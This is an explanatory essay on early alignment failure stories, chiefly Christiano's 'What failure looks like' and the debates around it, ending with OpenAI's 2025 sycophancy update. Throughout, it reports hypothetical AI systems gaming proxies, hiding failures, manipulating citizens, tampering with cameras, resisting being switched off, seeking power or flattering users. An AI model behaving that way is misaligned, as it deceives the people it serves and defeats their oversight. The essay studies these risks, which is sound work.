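# Early Failure Stories of Many AI Systems Optimizing What Can Be Measured

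## The research programme behind the stories and the picture they replaced

AI alignment is the study of how to build powerful AI systems that try to do what people want. Writers in the field have often described what might happen if that work fails, and the best-known early descriptions centred on a single machine. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*, which instead described a society that hands its work to many AI systems, each good at reaching measurable goals, until people can no longer steer society. He wrote a successor in 2021, the same year that Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told rival stories about automated companies. In 2025 another group described a similar loss of human influence, which they called gradual disempowerment.

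Christiano came to the subject from developing training methods. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, did alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. He was therefore working on how to supervise individual systems during the same years he wrote about a whole society going wrong.

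### One machine and its makers

The picture Christiano was arguing against owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) describes roughly the following scenario. AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Some cause accidents, but engineers fix the causes and the record improves, so people naturally conclude that smarter systems are safer. Then one group of researchers gets close to general machine intelligence. They test their system in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), where it behaves well, and better still as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out. Once the system is strong enough, it strikes, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

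The turn can happen without a long-laid plan. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do that by giving useful answers and earning money. A more capable version works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If the system already has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination, nobody can stop it. If it doesn't, it may hide the idea until it does. The argument for expecting one such system rather than many is that the first superintelligence could pull so far ahead of every rival that it would determine the future alone.

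The driverless trucks and drones in this account have mishaps and then improve, which reassures everyone. They play little part in the catastrophe, which comes out of one laboratory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had warned of the same kind of event, and the institute's illustrations also involve only a few characters. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* replaces the usual picture of the Terminator with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then cannot make it stop. The broom keeps going because Mickey specified its task badly, not because it bears him malice.

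Christiano thought this picture was probably wrong about how events would go, though not absurd. His judgement depended on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If takeoff were fast enough, he wrote, his expectations would move back towards the old picture, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory. The many-system story therefore rests on the forecast that firms and governments will have deployed capable AI widely before any single system could overpower everybody.

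### Two earlier stories without a villain

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had already written about disasters that nobody intends. His *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects examples of what he calls multipolar traps, in which many parties compete for one thing, such as profit, and can gain more of it by giving up something else they value, such as decent wages. Those who make the sacrifice grow while those who refuse fail, until every survivor has made it and nobody has an advantage.

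One of Alexander's examples is an Ethiopian coffee plantation. As long as it has to sell coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take, even fierce competition serves people fairly well. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs to satisfy workers and stops considering their interests, even though nobody there has become greedier. Alexander expects new technology to keep eroding physical limits, spare resources and the need to please customers and voters, leaving coordination (laws, norms and enforceable agreements) to hold competition back.

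*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that lowering selfishness to 95 per cent would nearly be enough for niceness to win. The point is fair where a few generous people can change what everyone else finds worthwhile, but weaker where competition drives generous people out of business. Alexander's sweatshop owner may well be a kind man who would like to pay more but can't.

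Two years later, in *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) applied the idea to automated firms. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program, and each step is sensible if the aim is profit. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the customers become other automated companies that need batteries for their trucks. If this happened everywhere, the result would be an economy with mines, roads, factories and high growth figures that no longer serves anybody.

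Alexander raised the obvious objection himself. The first companies had to sell to humans, later ones sell to companies that sell to humans, and people remain the shareholders at the bottom of the pile. A closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that buy only from each other, could form only by accident. He allowed one other route: if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the errors could add up to a great deal. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, disputed the values behind the idea, complaining that Alexander saw no worth in minds given over to work. (Robin Hanson is the economist whose book had prompted it.)

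Alexander's remedies are odd given his diagnosis. In both essays the trouble comes from many competitors, but the remedy depends on somebody getting the goals of an individual system right. In the 2014 essay, he puts his hope in a "Gardener", a single entity that stands above all competition and optimizes for human values. In the 2016 essay, he concludes that an ascended economy would turn the political problem of regulating corporations into the scientific problem of Friendly AI, an older name for something close to alignment. He did not believe this second story himself, because he expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before an economy could form around it.

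### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Christiano argued that people might build artificial general intelligence, able to replicate the full range of human behaviour, without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. They would use known learning techniques and much more computing power. He called this prosaic AGI, and his research began from the possibility that it would be built. Prosaic AI alignment is the work of aligning it.

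Christiano claimed only that the chance of building AGI with known methods was above 10 per cent, and his argument didn't require a much higher figure. If known methods might suffice, researchers could already study alignment almost as well as they could with the finished system. Prosaic AGI was also the most likely kind to arrive soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within fifteen years as it would if it came later. Some researchers at MIRI thought the task was probably infeasible without a much deeper theory of intelligence. Christiano answered that nobody had shown this rigorously, and that if it were true, the world badly needed to know because it would have to rely on coordination instead. By then MIRI was also interested in the prosaic case. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* sets out an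 agenda for systems that resemble present-day machine learning, and the first difficulty it lists is that a system's actions are hard to evaluate.

Christiano argued for this work by describing the danger of an automated company trained to maximize profit. Such a company would make cheaper widgets, but it would also lobby, manipulate and extort. Shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and its reward, and the law would restrain it only while it was weak. People could agree to deploy only deliberately limited systems, but anyone who cheated would gain an advantage. Competition among many parties was therefore part of the argument for prosaic alignment from the start, although the research he recommended was about training one system well.

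### Training signals, proxies and the overseer

In this kind of training, a system with a very large number of adjustable settings produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question. The output receives a score. An algorithm then changes the settings slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. These changes depend only on the score, so if the designers care about something that never affects the score, training does nothing to secure it.

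People often care about things that have no ready score, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually moves with what they care about. *What failure looks like* gives reported crime and actual crime as one example. Reported crime is a useful proxy as long as nobody searches very hard for ways to lower it. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 burglaries a year, residents report half, so the police record 500. One policy prevents a tenth of the burglaries, and the recorded number falls to 450. Another makes reporting so tedious that residents report only 40 per cent, and the recorded number falls to 400 although all 1,000 burglaries still happen. A training process that rewards low recorded crime will favour the second policy.

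*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, lists "reward hacking" among five practical research problems. The term covers any case in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. The paper presents all five as problems of accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, so both the fault and the repair lie in the system.

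A person can score an AI system's behaviour instead of a fixed formula. This overseer, who may use AI tools, supplies the training signal by judging what the system does. A good overseer would notice that the burglary figures had fallen for the wrong reason. But the overseer's approval is also a measured quantity, and it is only as reliable as the overseer's understanding. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do. Amplification and debate are attempts to avoid that choice by helping the overseer judge work beyond unaided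 human ability.

### Intent alignment

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gave a deliberately narrow answer to what the training should achieve: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This property, later called intent alignment, concerns A's motive rather than its competence. In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A has failed but is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted.

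Alignment here is a relation between two parties, as loyalty is. In an extended version of the example, a second operator also wants apples and has sent a second system to the same shop, where one bag is left. Each system is aligned with its own operator, and both remain aligned even if they wreck the shop fighting over the bag, provided each operator wants the apples badly enough to accept that. The definition applies to each pair separately and does not cover what the pairs do to one another or to the shopkeeper.

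Christiano knew that his narrow definition of alignment left problems out, but he preferred it because he thought those problems were much less urgent and would likely need entirely different techniques. In a talk on how the parts of alignment work fit together, he presented intent alignment as perhaps the minimum one would want from an AI. He also called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and one can't simply infer a system's motives from its training score. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximize it. A system trained to reduce recorded crime may end up pursuing that goal, or it may pursue something else that happened to produce low figures during training.

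### Structural risk

A month before Christiano's story appeared, two political scientists proposed a vocabulary for harms of the broken-shop kind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person does wrong with it, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, the environment and incentives that shape what people do. Their historical illustration is the European railway network of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. The trains ran as designed, nobody misused them, and they still helped to bring on the war. (Historians continue to dispute this, as the article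 admits.)

Structural pressures can also shape how a machine is built. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. Better engineering might have helped, but it would not have removed that pressure.

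The most useful part of the article is its test of whether changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. With a malicious user or a careless engineer, it would. In a structural case the danger would stay about the same, much as removing one skier does little for a slope that is ready to avalanche. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, later used the word differently in a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A case can be structural in the article's sense but not in Shah's, since one may blame the engineers who disabled the brakes and still think that others in their position would have done the same.

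Bostrom's catastrophe, at least as he tells it, fails the test for a structural cause because a more careful laboratory would have prevented it. Alexander's plantation passes. The test is harder to apply to stories about many AI systems because it involves changing only one agent at a time. Correcting one system among millions might achieve nothing, while correcting all of them might remove the danger completely. If so, the cause would be a defect that many systems share, and the number of systems would explain only why correcting one is not enough. If the danger remained even when every system faithfully tried to do what its operator wanted, the cause would be structural.

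Did Christiano and the writers who came after him model a structural failure, or a failure of individual systems repeated across a society? And why did the research meant to prevent the catastrophe keep focusing on one overseer and one system, when the catastrophe they described involved so many systems?

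## How measurable goals take over society in Christiano's 2019 story

Part I of *What failure looks like* starts with the example of getting a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone could try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts what Bob will do and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods suit any goal that people can measure easily and soon. But nobody can soon measure how well they have helped Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To help him with that, people have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. They need that understanding even to know what to learn from data.

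Christiano gives other examples of measurable goals that differ from what people actually want. A person can feel less uncertain without knowing more, or become wealthier on paper without gaining more control over anything. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and he expects machine learning to make this bias much stronger, because it can try an enormous number of strategies and search huge spaces of possible actions. That helps far more with winning Bob's vote than with advising him how to vote. Other researchers dispute that machine learning has this bias. At present, people steer society largely by thinking and talking about the future they want. In Christiano's story they continue to do so, perhaps as well as ever, but this has less and less influence compared with reasoning that trial and error has improved for measurable goals.

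### A police force, step by step

Christiano gives each institution only a sentence or two. Law enforcement is the easiest to follow all the way through, with some invented detail.

A city that wants its residents to be safe can't score a policing system on safety directly, so it uses two proxies: the number of complaints and how secure residents say they feel. At first the system improves both by making residents safer, for example by sending patrols to the right streets. Such improvements then become harder to find, but the search for better scores continues. In Christiano's story, the system eventually improves its scores by creating a false sense of security, hiding the failures of law enforcement, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens.

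Police forces have done a milder version of this without machine learning. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), a reconstruction of Part I, describes CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers then began to misreport crimes or leave them out of the records, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders to look busy. In one year New York's reported crime rate fell 80 per cent, while officers told interviewers that the true fall was about 40 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Clarke took these figures from a podcast and the lower one rests on officers' impressions. Clarke suggests that cities may still have ended up less safe than they would have been without CompStat, since other successful policies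 began at the same time.

When people notice such tricks, they repair the proxy. Donald Hobson, commenting under *What failure looks like*, imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the reporting form longer. He thought people would quickly notice, and would have to patch the system many times before it found a trick they missed. He concluded that any mismatch between its goals and theirs would stay fairly small, and that the result would be no worse than modern capitalism. Christiano agrees about the early period, when people improve the proxies and add ad hoc rules against manipulation and abuse. But Hobson's example also supports a gloomier conclusion, because each patch rules out only a trick that people could see, and the system keeps searching among the tricks they can't.

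Eventually the policing system becomes too complicated for anyone to check by reasoning about it. The city needs another system to audit it, and has to choose the auditor by trial and error too. If the city rewards the auditor for how few scandals come to light over the next five years, the auditor can score well by either preventing abuses or hiding them, so the original problem recurs over a longer timescale.

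It is less clear how soon inspection would fail. Clarke argued that CompStat's cheats got caught because outsiders can see fairly well into a human institution, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to interpret than people are, so replacing officers one at a time shouldn't make a department more opaque, though replacing the whole department with one system might. Clarke accepted that Part I was closer to replacing individuals, but doubted that a department of AI systems would be organised like a human one. People start in junior posts to learn the job and earn trust, but software may not need those posts. Competition could favour whatever arrangement works best, even if it is hard for outsiders to follow, and Shah agreed with this.

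Finally, suppose the city decides to switch the policing system off. Reported security will fall at once because the system has been keeping it high, and a system that plans well will act to avoid the loss. So will the systems that manage the mayor's popularity or make money for police contractors. Christiano imagines millions of systems with simple goals collectively opposing large-scale reform. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in 2021 that their efforts would mostly cancel out. They might on most questions, but a large-scale reform that would lower nearly all their scores gives them a common interest in opposing it, even if they never communicate.

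### Companies, investors and legislatures

The same thing happens in other institutions, with different proxies. Companies serve consumers as measured by profit, but eventually they make most of that profit through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies sometimes try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Later, the laws seem to work because the public has lost much of its ability to perceive those problems and hears increasingly convincing accounts of where the world is going.

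The investors deserve more attention than Christiano gives them. Alexander had pointed out that people would ultimately still be the shareholders in an automated economy. That remains true in Christiano's story, and the shareholders are richer than before, but owning shares is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because they can no longer use their money to get the results they choose. Voters have much the same problem with laws.

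### Why nobody can name the moment

In Christiano's story, this change happens gradually. People do get richer for a while, and the official figures look good because the AI systems are optimizing them. The forces that take control away from people resemble familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying or managers who serve themselves instead of their employers. Well-informed people can reasonably argue that the purposes AI systems pursue are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Much of the public feels vaguely that something has gone wrong, and populist movements demand reform but don't know what to change.

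The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether Christiano was predicting a catastrophe or describing current events. Mowshowitz thought civilization had already lost most of its ability to get anything that a short-term feedback loop can't measure. One would expect this sort of disagreement whether or not the process had begun, so it does little to show which is true.

A few governments may limit their use of the systems anyway. They fall behind quickly, because they give up growth and military strength that their rivals keep. The gap will look even larger than it is, because the systems elsewhere are working partly to make their countries appear prosperous. Voters in the cautious country can't easily tell how much of their neighbours' success is real.

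At this point the story fits what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk. Replacing one reckless government with a cautious one would leave the danger about the same. But Christiano presents the whole post as an account of what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. A government whose systems tried to do what it wanted, and worked about as well as its rivals' systems, would have much less reason to slow down. In Christiano's account, the systems are defective to begin with, and competition spreads them and keeps them running.

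### Why the loss might be permanent

AI systems don't directly cause human extinction in Part I, so whether it describes an existential catastrophe depends on whether people can recover. Clarke thought the original post was unclear about why they couldn't, and proposed five mechanisms that could prevent recovery.

The first is short-term incentives. A police chief may realise that a predictive system produces perverse results and still keep it, because dropping it would raise reported crime and damage the chief's career. Clarke's example of a perverse result was racial bias. Shah wasn't sure the example worked, since people might on reflection prefer a biased algorithm if it also meant less crime at lower cost. Clarke conceded this but added that people should also consider the risk of making such systems harder to remove later, when they are more powerful.

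The second mechanism is regulatory capture. The people who profit from the systems will lobby to keep them, as Facebook did in 2019, when it faced new regulation and spent $17 million lobbying the American government. The third is genuine ambiguity about whether anything is wrong. Defenders can point to rising figures, while critics may have only a sense that life isn't as good as it could be. These mechanisms delay a remedy, but they don't obviously rule one out forever.

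Clarke's fourth mechanism is dependency. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and would probably attack the research, but they would be very unlikely to give electricity up. People could depend on AI even more, because they would also lose skills. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would save money by closing most medical and law schools, and then nobody could take the work back. The fifth is opposition from the AI systems, which may deceive people about the state of the world or act directly against attempts to change the systems. Shah also considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in.

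Clarke looked for these mechanisms in history. Five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying the European Union over climate law, and individual power companies do better in the short term by burning fossil fuels, but the damage is irreversible because of physics rather than these mechanisms. Farming is a closer match. It arguably made life worse for thousands of years, partly through epidemics and hard labour, although experts dispute some of the evidence on diet. Farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers, and after a few generations they had too many people and too few hunting skills to go back.

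Clarke and Shah both found the colonisation of New Zealand to be the case most like Part I. The Māori were the only people there in 1769. Tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements about land use, confiscated land and fought wars. Although each tribe had good reason to trade, together they lost control of the country's future.

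Clarke called all this far from decisive, and suggested that someone look for cases in which the mechanisms failed to produce lock-in. New Zealand is also a difficult example because the British had their own purposes, which for a time made them useful trading partners. They were not trying to serve the Māori by some faulty measure. They resembled a misaligned system seeking influence at least as much as one optimizing a bad proxy. In a later remark, which a commenter copied under *What failure looks like*, Christiano similarly described the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and power-seeking as the main way the problem gets locked in.

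Clarke also worried that Part I could happen even if intent alignment were satisfactorily solved, but left that possibility for another time. It matters a lot to whether the story is structural. Competition, lobbying, ambiguity and dependency could all operate among people whose systems faithfully did what their operators wanted. Only the fifth mechanism needs systems that resist. Misaligned systems would therefore be essential to the story unless dependency could make the loss permanent by itself.

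It is also unclear how bad the permanent state would be. Clarke considered outcomes ranging from the slow extinction of humanity to a world much better than today's that still doesn't make full use of the resources humanity could reach in space. Christiano seemed to have in mind the upper part of that range, with people better off than now but only one influence among many. Clarke could not see why that would be the most likely result.

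### Robot armies and the length of the story

Some readers thought Part I described a gentle catastrophe. A Vox article said the post envisioned human irrelevance, not exactly extinction. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments that Christiano's phrasing encouraged people to think robot armies would not seize the world. Shulman expected that AI systems with bad proxies or a tendency to seek influence would end up controlling military force, and that humanity would be unable to fight back even if it united.

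Christiano agreed that robot armies were important in Part II, in which influence-seeking systems turn against people, but he didn't think they were a short-term concern in Part I. Developers could train a system to take actions that it predicted would lead to videos people rated as acceptable, and people would not accept videos of robots killing anyone. When society went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for any human.

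Shulman replied by quoting Christiano's own earlier warning that a system trained in this way might tamper with the camera, and asked whether he was now confident that no company would build such a system. Christiano wasn't, but he thought other failures were more likely. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to have solved enough of the problem to prevent the crudest disasters, at least for some time. Most ways of corrupting a camera would involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. This defence would eventually fail, but he thought that would happen late.

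Christiano conceded more on timing. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosively fast technological change, so people's inability to steer society would probably get worse quickly. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. It describes the last period in which people could have prevented disaster, which might seem brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. He thought the interval before a robot takeover might be about a year, depending on how early things went wrong. He said the most misleading part was the last sentence of Part I, in which people spread through the stars with their values as one force among many.

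This makes some of Clarke's mechanisms harder to fit in. A country that closes its medical schools takes more than a year to run short of doctors, so deskilling would have to happen earlier, while people still had control and were giving more and more work to AI. Clarke thought that faster change might alert people sooner but would also give them less time to respond. He guessed that it was worse on balance because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

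### Whether the systems are narrow tools

The phrase "trial and error" suggests something like a news feed that learns which posts hold people's attention without any model of why. Ngo first read Part I this way, as a story about narrow tools under competitive pressure, and found it implausible. A system that practises extortion has to avoid getting somebody arrested several months later. One that hides police failures has to defeat surveys and studies by people trying to uncover them. Ngo thought this would take broad reasoning and planning, and that a system capable of it sounded like the misaligned agents of the older stories.

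Christiano answered that he had never meant the systems to be narrow. In his story, they understand the world and know what they are doing. People are the ones who use trial and error, because they don't understand the systems and have to choose among them by their results. Ngo then added a note to his critique saying he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that section.

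The correction affects what Clarke had said about opposition. A narrow police service that had to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to anyone who kept quiet, but it wouldn't run an advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining was useless. More general systems could divide a reform movement, undermine its leaders or cut funding for research into better AI. Christiano's systems can do these things, so his account of failed reform makes more sense than it would with narrow tools. But they are also much closer to the influence-seeking systems of Part II. Christiano was unsure whether training would produce systems that pursued the measured goal or something unrelated to it, and didn't think the difference mattered much. Roughly, people get what they measure in Part I and don't get even that in Part II, and he expected a mixture of the two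 in the real world.

### Whether a half-lost world could last

Shulman doubted that society could stay in the condition Part I describes. If people had fairly aligned AI, he argued, they would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and largely reverse problems such as Facebook's manipulation of users to get clicks. If they could no longer reverse such problems, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control, and both kinds of state survived.

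Shah was also hopeful about recovery, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning. The commenter SoerenMind agreed with Shulman that things would end at one extreme or the other, but saw a problem with asking AI systems to solve alignment. Systems that aim at slightly the wrong thing may do the same on that task. This wouldn't matter if people could check the solutions, but then supervising the systems would have been relatively easy all along.

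Ngo raised the matter again in 2021, asking why people couldn't continue to work on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano answered that they might keep failing. The problem could be too hard, or large investment might come only five to ten years before the singularity. When people finally tried to replace the systems, they might find that they couldn't. Or they might never try, because everything looked fine and they could no longer perceive enough of the world to know otherwise.

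## Whether machine learning favours measurable goals

Part I depends on the claim that machine learning will help people reach goals they can measure much more than goals they can't. If it helped equally with both, the advice Bob gets on how to vote would improve about as fast as campaigns' methods of winning his vote, and people would have less reason to fear losing control. Christiano gave little argument for this claim in 2019, and readers soon asked him for one.

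### Vinegar, bouillon cubes and news feeds

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best mix of quantities within given limits. It made a wide class of problems solvable, and Dantzig tried it on his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever menu the computer produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

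*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 post, uses this story to argue that people try a new method on everything, find out where it doesn't work, and stop using it there, rarely causing large-scale harm in the process. The post points out that people still value love and justice even though computers can't calculate them, and suggests that modern machine learning should be no different.

One commenter replied that Part I is about a world in which AI is responsible for perhaps 90 per cent of the economy, which has no real precedent in history. Another pointed out that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore. A learning system often has to act in the world before anyone finds out what it does, and its mistakes are subtler. The second reply seems better. Dantzig knew without help that he couldn't drink 500 gallons of vinegar, so his story is reassuring about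 obviously bad answers, but Part I is about bad answers that people don't recognise on sight.

The post also asked where the evidence was, since companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of 2019 and a gradual process ought to show up well before AI matches human abilities. Commenters suggested two possible examples. The first was the trouble people were having with biased algorithms, since nobody can measure the fairness of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). The second came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that social media algorithms trained to get clicks had learned to change their users, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The commenter quoted him as saying that such an algorithm had "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy". That is plainly an exaggeration, and according to a note inside the quotation,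 Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, said the company had changed its system some time before. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of it.

The post's last objection is to singling out measurability, since machine learning in 2019 had many weaknesses and one could write a disaster story about each. It needed huge datasets, for example, so it was no use for questions such as what makes a country's GDP grow, where there are a few hundred data points at most. It was also bad at working out causes. A commenter answered that deep learning would probably overcome these other weaknesses, and that doing what people mean instead of what they measure was the ability most likely to stay out of reach.

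Measurability should also be treated separately because the owners of a system that pursues a bad measure may not know they have a problem. The system performs well by the only standard they are using. If a system misunderstands causes, it will often perform badly, and its owners will see this and have a commercial reason to fix it.

### A limit of current methods

Tobias Baumann, commenting on *What failure looks like*, thought Christiano had mistaken a limit of current methods for a property of advanced AI. He argued that people also pursue what is easy to measure, especially in organisations, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. He called the problems in the story perennial and found it hard to predict whether powerful AI would make them better or worse.

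Christiano conceded the main point, that AI is not generally or necessarily best at easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with the technology people had, which mostly works by trying many things and doing more of whatever succeeds. That requires some way of telling what has succeeded. He added that getting past this limit would in some real sense require "solving alignment". On this account, machine learning favours measurable goals for as long as alignment remains unsolved, and Baumann's optimism about general intelligence amounts to a prediction that someone will solve it.

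Other commenters suggested ways around the problem. John Maxwell asked why a system couldn't try many measurements and find out which generalises best. That would help against a single bad proxy, but if every measurement rises when people are deceived, the best one will too. Jan Kulveit thought human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world, though he said he didn't know whether this was true. If it is, a rich enough set of proxies could represent those values.

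Richard Ngo developed the most detailed version of Baumann's argument in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. Because nobody can train a system by repeatedly waiting ten years to see how its plans turn out, Ngo expected developers to train systems on short tasks that require good reasoning and then give them long ones. A system could not simply carry over a goal such as reducing reported crime, because doing that over ten minutes has little in common with doing it over ten years. It could more easily carry over a general habit of following instructions, which developers can teach with many varied examples. And a person can instruct a system to prevent crime just as easily as to lower the crime figures.

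Christiano replied that the same examples could instead teach the habit of doing whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two habits lead to the same behaviour as long as the person judges well. When the person is fooled, the second earns a better score, so training should favour it. He considered it a wide-open empirical question how far behaviour learned on short tasks extends to longer ones.

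Ngo then separated the measurements developers use in training from those people make afterwards, when deciding whether to keep a system, which can take more resources. A city could spend a year studying a policing system it has bought, though it couldn't spend that long producing each training score. Another participant suggested that the later checks could take 1,000 to 10,000 times the resources, because people need to make them only once. Ngo thought a system wouldn't game a check it had never trained on. Christiano expected a much smaller gap, because developers would design training to produce systems that pass the later checks. He also thought it was realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans. He saw a close to even chance that training on useful long-term outcomes would take too many resources.

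The argument matters because people usually discover that a proxy has failed through expensive, independent checks. If Ngo is right, these checks will keep working for some time after the training measure has become unreliable. If Christiano is right, each good check becomes part of the training, and people then need a new one.

### Better reasoning for people too

Shah's hope that people would use AI to improve their own reasoning is also an objection to the premise. To him, Part I seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, and he expected that people would by default solve the problems it describes. Ngo made a similar point using physical strength. Someone could have warned a few centuries ago that human muscle would lose out to machines. They would have been right, but people still decided what the machines were for.

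In reply to Ngo, Christiano accepted that AI would bring people enormous benefits and improve their ability to steer the future in many ways. He was concerned that their share of the influence would shrink, because human reasoning would no longer be the only kind deciding where society went. He rejected the comparison with machines replacing muscle because an engine is about as useful for one long-term goal as for another, whereas he thought automated reasoning would be easier to apply to goals resembling those used in training.

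So Shah's hope depends on whether the tools for thinking are free of the bias they are supposed to correct. If its training rewards answers Bob likes, an assistant that helps him work out how to vote may make him more confident without making him wiser.

Mowshowitz thought the process was already under way. He said that the problem was quite bad before machine learning existed and that machine learning had made it much worse. He found that even people interested in AI safety were nearly impossible to persuade with a concern that nobody could measure or make explicit.

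If Mowshowitz is right, part of the cause lies in how organisations compete. Christiano himself argued that organisations pursuing measurable goals succeed more often and so come to control a growing share of resources. This can happen without fiercer competition if AI makes measurable goals easier to reach. Ngo replied that this holds where success depends on people who look only at the figures, but not where it depends on reality. He argued that a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. He also doubted that the pressure on politicians was strong, since they ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP. Christiano answered that long-term survival and wealth are measurable too, and that successful firms use shorter-term figures as steps towards them. That is a fair description of firms, but a society whose firms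 are good at surviving may still not get what its members want.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Christiano's first example of a measurable goal was persuading someone, as opposed to helping them find out what is true. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that went wrong in much this way. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

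OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score each response on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and consistency with the company's written specification for its models. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

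The checks before release also went much as expected from Part I. The new version did well on the standard tests, though none of them measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model to see how it behaves, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the test and trial results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

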